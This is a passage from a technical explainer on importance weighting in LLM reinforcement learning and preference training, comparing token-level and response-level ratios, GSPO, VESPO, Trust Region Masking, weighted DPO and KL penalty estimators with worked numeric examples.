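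## Correcting each token or the whole response

The three-response example treated a response as one choice with one ratio. In a language model, that ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences compound. If every token in a 1,000-token response is 0.1% more likely under the trained policy than under the sampling policy, the response-level ratio is $1.001^{1000}\approx2.7$. At 1% per token, it is about 21,000. Most training systems avoid such large ratios by weighting each token by only its own ratio, but this changes what the gradient estimates.

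### What a token's own ratio leaves out

For the token at position $t$, the response-level ratio splits into three factors:

$$\rho=\Big(\prod_{s<t}\rho_s\Big)\;\rho_t\;\Big(\prod_{s>t}\rho_s\Big).$$

The product over earlier tokens corrects for how often the trained policy would have written the preceding text. The middle factor corrects the choice of the token itself, and the product over later tokens corrects the continuation, which determines the reward. The exact gradient multiplies every token's score by all three. The token-level gradient keeps only the middle one:

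$$g_{\text{token}}=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t\rho_t\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* calls the two omissions state mismatch and value mismatch. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that the token-level estimate is unbiased for a surrogate objective but not for $J$. According to *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), that surrogate measures how well the trained policy chooses each next token when the sampling policy writes the text before and after it.

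The value mismatch can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a model answers a question either by working through it or by guessing, and both the sampling policy and the trained policy choose each opening half the time, so the opening token's ratio is always 1. Guesses are right 50% of the time. Worked answers are right 10% of the time under the sampling policy and 90% of the time under the trained policy. If one parameter controls the opening, as in the earlier two-response example, its token-level gradient is $0.25\times(0.1-0.5)=-0.1$, which favors guessing. The true gradient is $0.25\times(0.9-0.5)=+0.1$, which favors working through the question. A constant baseline can't fix this, because it cancels from the difference between the two openings.

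The state mismatch changes how much weight each context gets in the gradient. If the sampling policy had started only 10% of its responses by showing its working, and the trained policy does so 50% of the time, the token-level gradient for how to finish a worked answer would be five times too small.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the ratios up to and including the current token. This corrects for the earlier text and has lower variance than the full product. The paper's proof that the gradient is unbiased assumes that each token's advantage is known and already reflects how the trained policy would continue. But its training algorithm gives every token the same advantage, computed from the stored response's reward. In the example, the opening token has no predecessors, so its weight is still 1 and its gradient is still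 −0.1.

### How bias and variance grow with length

Li and Liu (2025) compare the two corrections by how their errors grow with the number of tokens $T$. They find that the bias of the token-level gradient grows at most as $T^2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions. (Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.)

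To derive this rate, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that no token's score vector is longer than $G$. The token-level gradient is a sum of $T$ terms, and each term averages over the wrong distribution for the other $T-1$ tokens. Each of those tokens adds at most $\Delta$ to the total variation distance, so the bias is at most $2G\,T(T-1)\Delta$. The gradient can be as long as $GT$, and relative to that maximum, the bound grows in proportion to response length. With $\Delta=0.0001$, it is 20% at 1,000 tokens and 200% at 10,000. This is a worst case, since errors at different tokens can cancel.

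The response-level ratio has no such bias, but its variance can grow exponentially with response length. If each token's ratio has variance $\chi^2$ given the preceding text, the mean square of the response-level ratio is $(1+\chi^2)^T$. If token ratios typically deviate from 1 by 10%, then $\chi^2=0.01$ and the mean square is about 21,000 at 1,000 tokens. By the usual rule for effective sample size, 21,000 such responses are about as informative as one response drawn from the trained policy. If the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normally distributed, half the ratios are below 0.007, although their average is 1.

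Li and Liu consider the token-level bias tolerable when the policies differ only because of parameter updates, since clipping can limit those updates. When software or the model's architecture also contributes to the mismatch, they think the bias is too large and prefer a truncated response-level ratio. Truncation brings back the loss of probability mass described in the previous section. In the 1,000-token example, a cap of 2 would remove about 84% of the trained policy's probability mass.

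Their analysis grew out of an earlier post by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), who have since corrected several of its derivations. The two growth rates don't depend on those corrections because they follow from the short arguments above.

### Trust Region Masking

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds a different error, the gap between the true change in average reward and the change that the token-level surrogate predicts. At each position, the classical bound multiplies the change in the next-token distribution by the change in the distribution of earlier text. The second factor can grow in proportion to the position, so the sum over a response of $T$ tokens can grow as $T^2$.

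They tighten the second quantity. KL divergence adds up token by token, and total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, a result known as Pinsker's inequality. The distance between the two distributions of earlier text therefore grows at most with the square root of the position. Let $D$ be the largest KL divergence of any next-token distribution, and $D_{\text{seq}}$ the divergence for a whole response, both measured from the sampling policy to the trained one. For 4,096 tokens and $D=10^{-4}$, the bounds are:

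| Bound | Formula for small divergences | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T(T-1)D$ | 1,677 |
| Pinsker's inequality on earlier text | $\tfrac43T^{3/2}D$ | 35.0 |
| Whole-response divergence | $2T\sqrt{D\,D_{\text{seq}}}$ | 8.2 |

The last value assumes $D_{\text{seq}}=0.01$, so the average token diverges about 40 times less than the worst one. If all tokens diverged equally, the same formula would give 52. Even the value of 8.2 means that the bound guarantees improvement only if an update raises the surrogate by more than that, although the reward can't exceed 1. The 2025 paper describes its guarantees as the first "non-vacuous" ones for long responses. In the ICML 2026 abstract, Li and colleagues write only that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds," which is fairer. The bound based on Pinsker's inequality falls to 1 only when $D$ is about 3 in a million.

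Per-token clipping can't enforce a limit on $D$, because $D$ is a maximum over every context the policies might reach. Removing one token's gradient doesn't undo an existing divergence, and the remaining tokens still follow text generated by the sampling policy. A mismatch between the generation and training software can also inflate the ratios that PPO leaves unclipped when the advantage is negative. If the generation software assigns a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software assigns it 0.9, PPO pushes the token's probability down with a weight of 900.

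Trust Region Masking drops a whole response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold $\delta$. *FlashREINFORCE* also accepts or rejects whole responses, on the grounds that masking individual tokens doesn't change the contexts of the other tokens.

Dropping a response doesn't reduce the divergence between the policies. The guarantee requires $D\le\delta$ in every reachable context, including those that no sampled response visited, and it applies to the surrogate before any responses are removed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and treat an acceptance rate above 70% as reasonable evidence that the condition roughly holds, though this rate could fail to reveal a rare context with a large divergence.

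The mask also keeps short responses more often, because they have fewer tokens that could exceed the threshold. If each token has a 1-in-10,000 chance of exceeding it, a 1,000-token response is kept 90% of the time and a 10,000-token response 37% of the time. The paper proposes a variant that adjusts for length.

In their experiments on mathematics with checkable answers, an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed under PPO clipping and trained stably with $\delta=0.05$. At $\delta=0.1$, training collapsed unless they also limited the average divergence within each response. A threshold of 0.05 is more than 15,000 times the divergence at which the Pinsker-based bound reaches 1, so the bound doesn't explain why these runs were stable.

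### The case for token-level weights

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, defend the token-level objective as a first-order approximation. They are members of Alibaba's Qwen team. If each token's ratio is $1+\delta_t$, with $\delta_t$ small, then

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t.$$

Multiplying the right side by the reward, averaging over the sampling policy and differentiating gives exactly the token-level gradient. Near the sampling policy, a step that improves the token-level objective should therefore also improve the true objective.

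The approximation is less accurate for the gradient than for the objective. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, expand the gradient and find that token-level weighting drops the terms in which one token's ratio multiplies another token's score. With the reward included, these are

$$\sum_{s\neq t}\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\rho_s-1)\,R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

The error in the objective shrinks with the square of the distance between the policies, but the error in the gradient shrinks only in proportion to the distance. For a 1,000-token response, the token-level gradient keeps 1,000 terms and drops 999,000 of these cross terms. The $T^2$ in Li and Liu's bound also comes from the number of cross terms, so the two analyses are compatible. They differ over whether the policies stay close enough in practice. In the example of working and guessing, if training had raised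 the success rate of worked answers only from 10% to 11%, the true gradient would be −0.0975, and the token-level gradient of −0.1 would be a good estimate.

Zheng and colleagues split each token's ratio into engine mismatch and the effect of parameter updates since the response was generated. The approximation holds only when both are small. This is harder to achieve in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, because a tiny numerical difference can change which experts are used. Routing Replay makes the training software reuse the experts recorded for the old policy, which keeps the ratios closer to 1. But the policy being optimized then uses a different routing than it would without replay, which is another source of bias.

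The experiments used mathematics problems and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with 8-bit arithmetic for generation and 16-bit for training. With one update per batch, the token-level ratio corrected only the mismatch between the generation and training engines. It gave the best and most stable results, and training collapsed quickly without it. Adding Routing Replay here didn't improve performance. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early without either clipping or Routing Replay. With eight updates, it also mattered which experts were replayed.

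These runs are strong evidence for using token-level ratios rather than no ratio when the engines disagree. They don't compare token-level with response-level ratios, and because they truncated the ratios at 5, they don't test the exact token-level gradient.

### Dividing by length

Five months earlier, several of the same researchers had argued against token-level weights. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that a token's ratio can't correct the next-token distribution because it uses only one sample from that distribution. But one sample is enough for an unbiased estimate, and averaging over a batch reduces the noise, so this objection is about variance. They also argue that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. Finally, they report that in a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model, about 10% of the experts used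 for the same response changed after one update, which made token-level ratios fluctuate.

Their method, GSPO, gives every token in a response the same weight, the geometric mean of the token-level ratios:

$$s(y)=\rho(y)^{1/T}.$$

If every token has a ratio of 1.01, the weight is 1.01 however long the response is, but the exact response-level ratio at 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. This keeps the variance low by removing most of the correction. Shen and colleagues show that the weights shift the samples toward a distribution proportional to $\mu^{1-1/T}\pi_\theta^{1/T}$, which is close to the sampling policy $\mu$ when $T$ is large.

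GSPO then applies PPO-style clipping to $s$, with a range of 0.9997 to 1.0004. Weights in this range are so close to 1 that GSPO is almost the ratio-free gradient, combined with a rule for masking whole responses. The upper limit corresponds to a response-level ratio of about 1.5 at 1,000 tokens and 55 at 10,000, so the probability of a long response can change much more before GSPO clips it.

Length introduces a second bias. Differentiating $s$ produces a factor of $1/T$, so a response's score gets the weight $s/T$. Even on fresh samples, where every ratio is 1, each token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the influence of a token in a 100-token response with the same advantage. So the gradient is biased for $J$ from the first step, unlike the gradients of the previous section's rules. In the Qwen team's later runs, dividing by length lowered accuracy but didn't make training unstable.

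The GSPO paper compares its method with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which applies PPO clipping to token-level ratios and scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. GSPO trained more efficiently on mathematics and code, although it clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did. GRPO's objective also divides by length, so this comparison can't isolate the drawbacks of that division.

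### Soft weights and acceptance tests

VESPO keeps the full response-level ratio but reduces the weight of extreme values smoothly. As with a cap, a weight $\varphi(\rho)$ shifts the samples toward another distribution, here proportional to $\mu\,\varphi(\rho)$. Shen and colleagues look for a distribution that stays close to $\mu$ and leans toward responses with high ratios, while keeping the average ratio below a limit. The solution, scaled so that a ratio of 1 has weight 1, is

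$$\varphi(\rho)=\rho^{a}\,e^{b(1-\rho)}.$$

Exact weighting is the case $a=1$, $b=0$. In the experiments they set $a=2$ and $b=3$ for positive advantages, and $a=3$ and $b=2$ for negative ones, which they chose by performance. The weights then differ greatly from the exact ratio:

| Response-level ratio | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| GSPO's $s$ at 1,000 tokens, before clipping | 0.9993 | 1 | 1.0007 | 1.0016 |
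| VESPO, positive advantage | 1.12 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| VESPO, negative advantage | 0.34 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.04 |

VESPO gives a good response that has become half as likely more weight than one that has become twice as likely. With a ratio of 5, the good response in the three-response example would lose almost all of its contribution, as it does under masking. The weight never exceeds 1.24, so no single response can dominate a batch through its ratio. But responses with very small ratios also get almost no weight. In the 1,000-token example with a 10% deviation per token, a response with the median ratio and a positive advantage would have a weight below 0.001. VESPO's gradient is still exact when every ratio is 1, because it doesn't divide by length.

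On math problems with checkable answers, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with VESPO averaged 70.0% accuracy at eight updates per batch, compared with 59.1% for GSPO and 57.0% for GRPO. At 64 updates per batch, VESPO averaged 61.8%, GSPO 47.6% and GRPO 48.6%. When Shen and colleagues divided the logarithm of VESPO's ratio by response length, training collapsed around step 350.

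Part of VESPO's advantage probably comes from how it handles changing experts. In a separate test of engine mismatch, GRPO with Routing Replay matched the training reward of VESPO without Routing Replay. On an 8-billion-parameter model without experts, VESPO only tied, at 60.9%, with a method that applies smooth weights to individual tokens.

Selective importance sampling is a token-level compromise that borrows from rejection sampling. Rejection sampling turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by keeping each draw with a probability proportional to its ratio and discarding the rest. The selective version gives an accepted token a weight of 1, while a rejected token stays in the batch with its ordinary ratio. If a token with ratio $\rho_t$ passes with probability $q$, its average weight is

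$$q+(1-q)\rho_t=\rho_t+q(1-\rho_t).$$

A token's average weight lies between its ratio and 1. For example, a token with a ratio of 3 that passes the test half the time has an average weight of 2. Under true rejection sampling, the accepted tokens would follow the trained policy's next-token distribution. Keeping the rejected tokens loses that property but keeps the weights closer to 1. The test also takes the stored earlier text as given, so the state and value mismatches remain.

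### Ratios computed on different text

So far, both probabilities in a ratio have been conditioned on the same preceding text, but this can fail when training agents. An agent works over many turns, calling tools and reading their output, and its history can grow so long that the system shortens or summarizes it before the model writes the next turn. The training software may then compute probabilities on the full history, even though the model saw only the shortened version.

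Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTPO* that the importance ratio no longer corrects for the distribution that produced a token if the agent generated it after reading a summary but the training software recomputes its probability on the full history. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 0.8 after reading the summary and 0.4 after reading the full history. If the parameters haven't changed, the correct ratio is 1, but the software divides 0.4 by the logged 0.8 and gets 0.5.

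Their formula describes this case, but they attribute the problem to the denominator, which is wrong only if the software recomputes both probabilities on the full history. The ratio is then $0.4/0.4=1$, which looks harmless, but the gradient changes how the model behaves after text it never saw during generation. Using the logged probability as the denominator at least gives a valid token-level correction for a policy that reads the full history. That correction is biased for the agent developers will run if that agent reads summaries.

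The remedy is to store the exact text the model received and compute both probabilities on it. RTPO does this, and also trains the last turn first and compares several continuations from the same point. Li and colleagues report improvements of 21.5% over methods that treat the whole interaction as one response and 10.8% over turn-by-turn methods. Because RTPO combines these changes, those figures don't show how much of the improvement came from using the stored text.

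## How weights change the solution of a preference loss

DPO trains on labeled pairs rather than rewards, and a weight can enter its loss in two places. It can multiply the whole loss of a pair, or it can multiply the log-ratio of a single token inside the margin. Weighting whole pairs can distort every gradient step and still leave the final policy unchanged, but unequal token weights inside the margin change which policy minimizes the loss.

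### Weights outside the loss

Suppose a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $P$, and the pair has weight $w$. Averaged over the judge's labels, the pair's loss and the slope of that loss in the margin are

$$-w\big[P\log\sigma(m)+(1-P)\log\sigma(-m)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad -w\,\big(P-\sigma(m)\big).$$

For any positive weight $w$, the slope is zero when $\sigma(m)=P$. The weight therefore changes the size of the slope at other margins but not the margin where it is zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model could choose every pair's margin separately, the log-odds $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ would be the only minimizer.

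The margins in DPO can't be set separately, because each is the difference between two responses' scores. But if Bradley-Terry holds, the log-odds are $r(y)-r(y')$, so one set of scores can give every pair a margin equal to its log-odds. The slope of each pair's expected loss with respect to its margin is then zero, and so is any weighted sum of these slopes. With unlimited data and a model that can represent the policy with these scores, a positive detached weight that doesn't depend on the label gives the same solution as no weight.

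Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the DPO solution is the same under every sampling policy that covers all responses if and only if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Multiplying each pair by a weight for each of its two responses has the same effect as changing the sampling policy, so the result also applies to such weights, truncated or not.

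In the reward-based three-response example, capping the weights changed where training converged because the gradient terms for different responses had to cancel. The pairwise loss doesn't depend on this cancellation, since each pair's gradient term reaches zero on its own.

Before training converges, the gradient can still be badly wrong as an estimate of the on-policy gradient, which comes from averaging the loss over pairs that the trained policy itself generates, with the weights detached. Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% and A to C 88%, and all margins start at zero. Up to a common factor, the first update changes B's score by $0.23\,(w_{BC}-w_{AB})$. Training on a dataset that consists mostly of B–C pairs raises B's score, while training on pairs from a policy that mostly generates A–B pairs would lower it. Both runs end with A one point above B and B one point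 above C.

The condition that weights ignore the label is easy to violate. If the pair has weight $w_1$ when the judge picks $y$ and $w_0$ when the judge picks $y'$, the margin settles at

$$m=\log\frac{P}{1-P}+\log\frac{w_1}{w_0}.$$

The exact importance weight is the same whichever response wins, because it is the product of the two responses' ratios. Separate caps for preferred and rejected responses break this symmetry. With a cap of 2 for preferred responses and 1 for rejected ones, a pair with ratios of 5 and 1 gets a weight of 2 if the first response wins and 1 if it loses. The unequal weights add 0.69 to the margin, and more data doesn't remove this bias.

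*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for its weights, which reduce the influence of uncertain pairs. Each weight depends on the average uncertainty of the two responses, so swapping the preference label doesn't change it.

### When the preferences or the model don't fit

Statisticians studied this problem as covariate shift, where the inputs are distributed differently in training than in use but the relation between input and label stays the same. For a preference loss, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the judge's choice.

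*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) compares weights for fitting a model when the training and test inputs have different distributions. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting reproduces the true relation, the best weight in large samples is the ratio of the test input density to the training input density, while equal weights are best if the model is correctly specified. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies between the two. For preference pairs, the density ratio is the exact importance weight.

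The preferences themselves can cause misspecification. Wills and colleagues point out that score differences must sum to zero around any triangle of responses, and that a larger model can't remove this restriction. If judges prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, Bradley-Terry requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, they still rank A above B and B above C, but no set of scores fits all three rates.

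The weights then determine the compromise. With equal weights on the three pairs, the margin between A and C is 1.37. If the sampling policy generates B only a tenth as often as A or C, the margin is 1.05, close to the 1.0 that would fit the A–C preferences alone. Chen and colleagues stress that more data doesn't remove this dependence. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly concludes, without assuming Bradley-Terry, that DPO and reward-based training can converge to very different policies because the DPO solution depends on how the preferred and rejected responses are distributed.

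Misspecification can also come from a policy with too few parameters. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct an example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The labels follow Bradley-Terry and are unlimited in number, but the policy has only one parameter. Its probabilities are proportional to $(e^\theta,\,e^{-\theta},\,1)$, so it can't favor the second response without disfavoring the first. The reference policy is uniform, with $\theta=0$. Solving the example at $\beta=1$ gives:

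| Weights on the pairs | $\theta$ | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more on the first and third responses | 0.40 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Untrained reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Equal | −0.43 | 0.48 | 2.17 |
| Exact importance weights for uniform samples | −0.87 | 0.63 | 2.36 |
| Optimum of the KL-penalized reward | −1.00 | 0.66 | 2.42 |

Overweighting one pair leaves the policy worse than before training. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this can happen. The importance weights in the fourth row, recalculated until the policy stops changing, close most of the gap between equal weighting and the optimum. Some of the gap remains because the policy that best fits the judges' choices is not quite the one with the best penalized reward.

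Recalculating weights from the trained policy also creates a feedback loop. Chen and colleagues analyze a policy that developers repeatedly retrain to convergence on its own samples. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, and the reference policy is fixed and uniform. In the usual notation, their condition implies that the policy keeps oscillating if $\beta$ is below about 0.53. It would also oscillate if exact reweighting replaced the new samples. If the weights instead change after every small gradient step, a policy that starts near uniform spirals back to the uniform policy.

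### Finite data and weights of zero

When the model is correctly specified, weighting has a drawback and no benefit. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that no method can then beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, even if the density ratios are unbounded. Under some forms of misspecification, weighted maximum likelihood is optimal, but its guarantee requires bounded ratios.

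Weighting reduces precision more for pairs than for single responses because each pair's weight is a product of two ratios. If the mean square of a response's ratio is 4 and the two responses are independent, the mean square of the pair's weight is 16. If all pairs are also equally informative, 16,000 weighted pairs determine the scores about as precisely as 1,000 unweighted ones.

Ackermann and colleagues' error bound for weighted reward models grows in proportion to the largest weight. Its sampling term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so doubling the largest weight quadruples the number of pairs required to keep that term the same. They also describe Shimodaira's compromise of raising each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. GSPO's length-normalized ratio has this form, with $\eta=1/T$.

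Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, so the observed preference is 100% for one response and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. If the pairs don't share parameters, each margin eventually grows like the logarithm of its weight times the number of steps. A pair with ten times the weight of another therefore has a margin about 2.3 larger when training stops. At $\beta=0.1$, that is a difference of 23 in the log-ratios $h_\theta$, so the weights matter a great deal even though every margin would grow to infinity with unlimited training.

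Such differences matter less for getting the order right as training continues. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes earlier experiments on neural classifiers in which weighting mattered early in training but had less effect once the network had separated the two classes.

Weights of zero can also leave a response's score undetermined. Under Bradley-Terry, masking one pair is harmless if other comparisons still connect its responses. For example, A–B and B–C pairs determine the margin between A and C. But if masking removes every pair that includes C, the loss no longer determines C's score. In a policy with a separate logit for each response, C's logit keeps its initial value, while in a language model C's score depends on how training on other responses generalizes. Truncation at any positive cap avoids this problem because all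 the weights stay positive.

### Letting the gradient pass through the weight

If the software doesn't detach the weight, the gradient gains a second term. Write $\ell$ for a pair's loss and $w$ for the product of its likelihood ratios. Then

$$\nabla(w\ell)=w\,\nabla\ell+w\,\ell\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

Since $\ell$ is always positive, gradient descent on the second term lowers the probability of both responses. This reduces the weighted loss by shrinking the weight, without improving how the policy ranks the pair.

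With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of zero, the ordinary DPO gradient pushes the preferred response's log-probability up with a strength of 0.05 and the rejected one's down by the same amount. The extra term pushes both down with a strength of 0.69, so the net push on the preferred response is 0.64 downward. For any $\beta$ up to 1, this net push is downward at every margin $m$, because $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is always larger than $\sigma(-m)$. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids the extra term by detaching the weights.

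When a pair's weight exceeds the cap, truncation makes the weight constant, so the extra term disappears and the pair keeps its ordinary DPO gradient. In the reward-based case, by contrast, differentiating through a capped ratio removed the response's entire gradient.

Some methods include the second term on purpose. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) minimizes the average loss on pairs that the trained policy itself generates, so the gradient of this loss must account for how each update changes those pairs. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) derives the same kind of term for rankings of several responses. Detaching the weight would bias the gradient for these objectives.

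With exact ratios and unlimited samples, the constant part of the downward push averages out, as a baseline does. The remainder favors pairs with a below-average loss. At the ordinary DPO solution, the average loss is 0.69 for a pair on which judges split evenly and 0.33 for a pair on which 90% agree. A policy can therefore lower the on-policy loss by generating pairs whose labels are easier to predict, so the solution of the on-policy loss can differ from the DPO solution even when Bradley-Terry holds. On a small fixed dataset, the push doesn't average out, and it moves probability from the responses in the dataset to text that no judge has compared.

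A fall in the probabilities of both responses doesn't prove that the weight is undetached. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that ordinary DPO can therefore also increase the margin by making both responses less likely, if it lowers the rejected one more.

### Token weights inside the margin

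Methods that weight individual tokens usually put the weights inside $\sigma$. In the form that Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, use, the margin is

$$m=\beta\Big(\sum_t a_t h_t(y_w)-\sum_t a_t h_t(y_l)\Big),$$

where each response has its own weights $a_t$. The term $h_t(y)$ is token $t$'s share of $h_\theta(y)$, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probabilities under the trained and reference policies, given the text before it. The loss still pulls each pair toward $\sigma(m)=P$, but $m$ is now a different function of the policy. The solution therefore changes even if Bradley-Terry holds, the model is perfectly flexible and data are unlimited.

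Consider a preferred response of two tokens, and suppose the rejected response doesn't change. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward difference of 1 requires the weighted log-ratios to sum to 10. Many combinations satisfy this. If the tokens have separate, equally sensitive parameters, gradient descent moves each one in proportion to its weight, because the weight multiplies its gradient. This gives:

| Token weights | First token's log-ratio | Second token's log-ratio | Whole response |
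|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 and 0.2 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.67 and 0.33 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 6.9 |

Halving both weights doubles both moves, as halving $\beta$ would, because the loss contains only the product $\beta a_t$, the token's effective beta. A method that gives every token a weight below 1 therefore weakens the constraint to stay near the reference policy, whatever its weights were meant to measure. *GAW-PO* (2026) limits only the weights of rejected tokens to between 0 and 1, which lowers the effective beta for those tokens and leaves it unchanged for preferred tokens.

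In the table, tokens with high weights move more, even though their effective beta is larger, which normally keeps a policy closer to its reference. This happens because the table describes training on a single pair, which fixes only the weighted sum. With enough comparisons, the data also determine how much reward each token contributes, and tokens with high weights then move less.

For example, suppose each of two positions has a good and a bad token, equally likely under the reference policy. Each good token adds 1 to the reward, and $\beta=1$. Without weights, the policy chooses the good token 73% of the time at both positions. With weights of 1 and 0.2, the log-odds of the good token are $1/1=1$ and $1/0.2=5$. The first position stays at 73%, while the second moves further from the reference policy, to 99.3%, because its weight is lower.

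Huang and colleagues derive their loss from an objective whose KL penalty has the same token weights, and they describe the stronger penalty on important tokens as a safeguard against exploiting flaws in the reward. In general, their derivation gives only a near-optimal policy. The policy is exactly optimal if each weight depends only on the position and the preceding text, as in the example above. In their method, the weights come from the model's attention while it compares two complete responses, so a token's weight can also depend on later text and on the other response.

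*TUR-DPO* combines a weight outside the margin with a bonus inside it for responses whose reasoning scores well. If the bonus difference for a pair is $b$, the loss is minimized when $\beta\,(h_\theta(y)-h_\theta(y'))+b=r(y)-r(y')$, so the policy learns the reward difference minus $b$. For example, if the reward difference is 1 and $b$ is 0.4, the policy learns a difference of only 0.6. With a fixed bonus and ideal data, the policy therefore favors high-scoring reasoning less than it would under DPO, although Abas and colleagues intend the bonus to reward such reasoning.

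### Telling a correction from a change of regularization

A weighted method that scores better than plain DPO may have corrected for the sampling policy, or its weights may just have made the updates a better size. When the weights multiply the loss, their average acts like a learning rate. With plain gradient descent, halving every weight halves every step, so the same number of steps leaves the policy closer to the reference policy. A fair comparison therefore scales the weights to average 1, tunes the learning rate separately for each method, and uses the same pairs, labels and $\beta$. It also compares the policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, measured on newly generated text.

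When the weights are inside the margin, the unweighted baseline also needs its own search over $\beta$, even if the weights average 1, as they do in Huang and colleagues' work. The response's log-ratio changes in proportion to $\sum_t a_t/\sum_t a_t^2$, which depends on how uneven the weights are. In the two-token example, weights of 1.67 and 0.33 change the log-ratio by 6.9, while equal weights with the same average change it by 10.

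A better control is to shuffle the weights among the tokens of a response or among the pairs in the dataset. This preserves their average and spread but breaks the link between each weight and what it was supposed to measure. If the shuffled weights work equally well, the original ones didn't help by correcting anything.

If the original weights do better, they contain useful information, but that information may be unrelated to the sampling policy. Fresh data can help test whether the benefit comes from correcting for off-policy data. When the trained policy has just generated the pairs and there is no engine mismatch, every exact likelihood ratio is 1, so such a correction should have no advantage over unweighted training. Any advantage that remains must come from something else.

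## Bias in the penalty for leaving the reference model

The KL penalty, the other term in the alignment objective, is also an average over responses. DPO builds the penalty into its loss on stored pairs, but methods that train on a reward directly have to estimate the penalty from samples. An estimate can have the right value on average and still give the wrong gradient, because the gradient must also account for how an update changes which responses the policy generates.

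### Three estimators and two places to use them

The penalty is the average of $h=\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the trained policy's own responses. Three common ways to estimate it from one response are

$$k_1=h,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12h^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-h}-1+h.$$

The first estimator, $k_1$, comes directly from the definition. It is correct on average but can be negative for a single response, although the true divergence never is. The second, $k_2$, is never negative and is less noisy when the policies are close, but its average is slightly wrong. The third adds $e^{-h}-1$ to $k_1$. Since $e^{-h}=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ averages to 1 under the trained policy, this leaves the average unchanged, and it usually reduces the noise. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) explains why $k_2$ is a good estimator despite its bias and how to remove that bias, but it covers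 estimating the divergence's value, not its gradient.

Training software can put an estimator in the loss and differentiate it directly, as GRPO does with $k_3$ for each token. Or it can subtract the estimator from the reward as a detached number, which the policy gradient then multiplies by the score $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Preference training with PPO traditionally did this with $k_1$. The product rule shows what each choice computes:

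$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla k]}_{\text{in the loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]}_{\text{in the reward}}.$$

Placing the estimator in the loss gives only the first term, and placing it in the reward gives only the second. For $k_1$, the first term is the average score, which is zero, so the second term is the whole gradient of the KL penalty, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[h\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$. So $k_1$ is correct in the reward but useless in the loss, where it has the same effect as giving every response a constant reward of $-\beta$.

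Differentiating $k_2$ gives $h\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is the correct gradient even though the value of $k_2$ is biased. Differentiating $k_3$ gives $(1-e^{-h})\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The 1 averages to zero, and the rest averages to

$$-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

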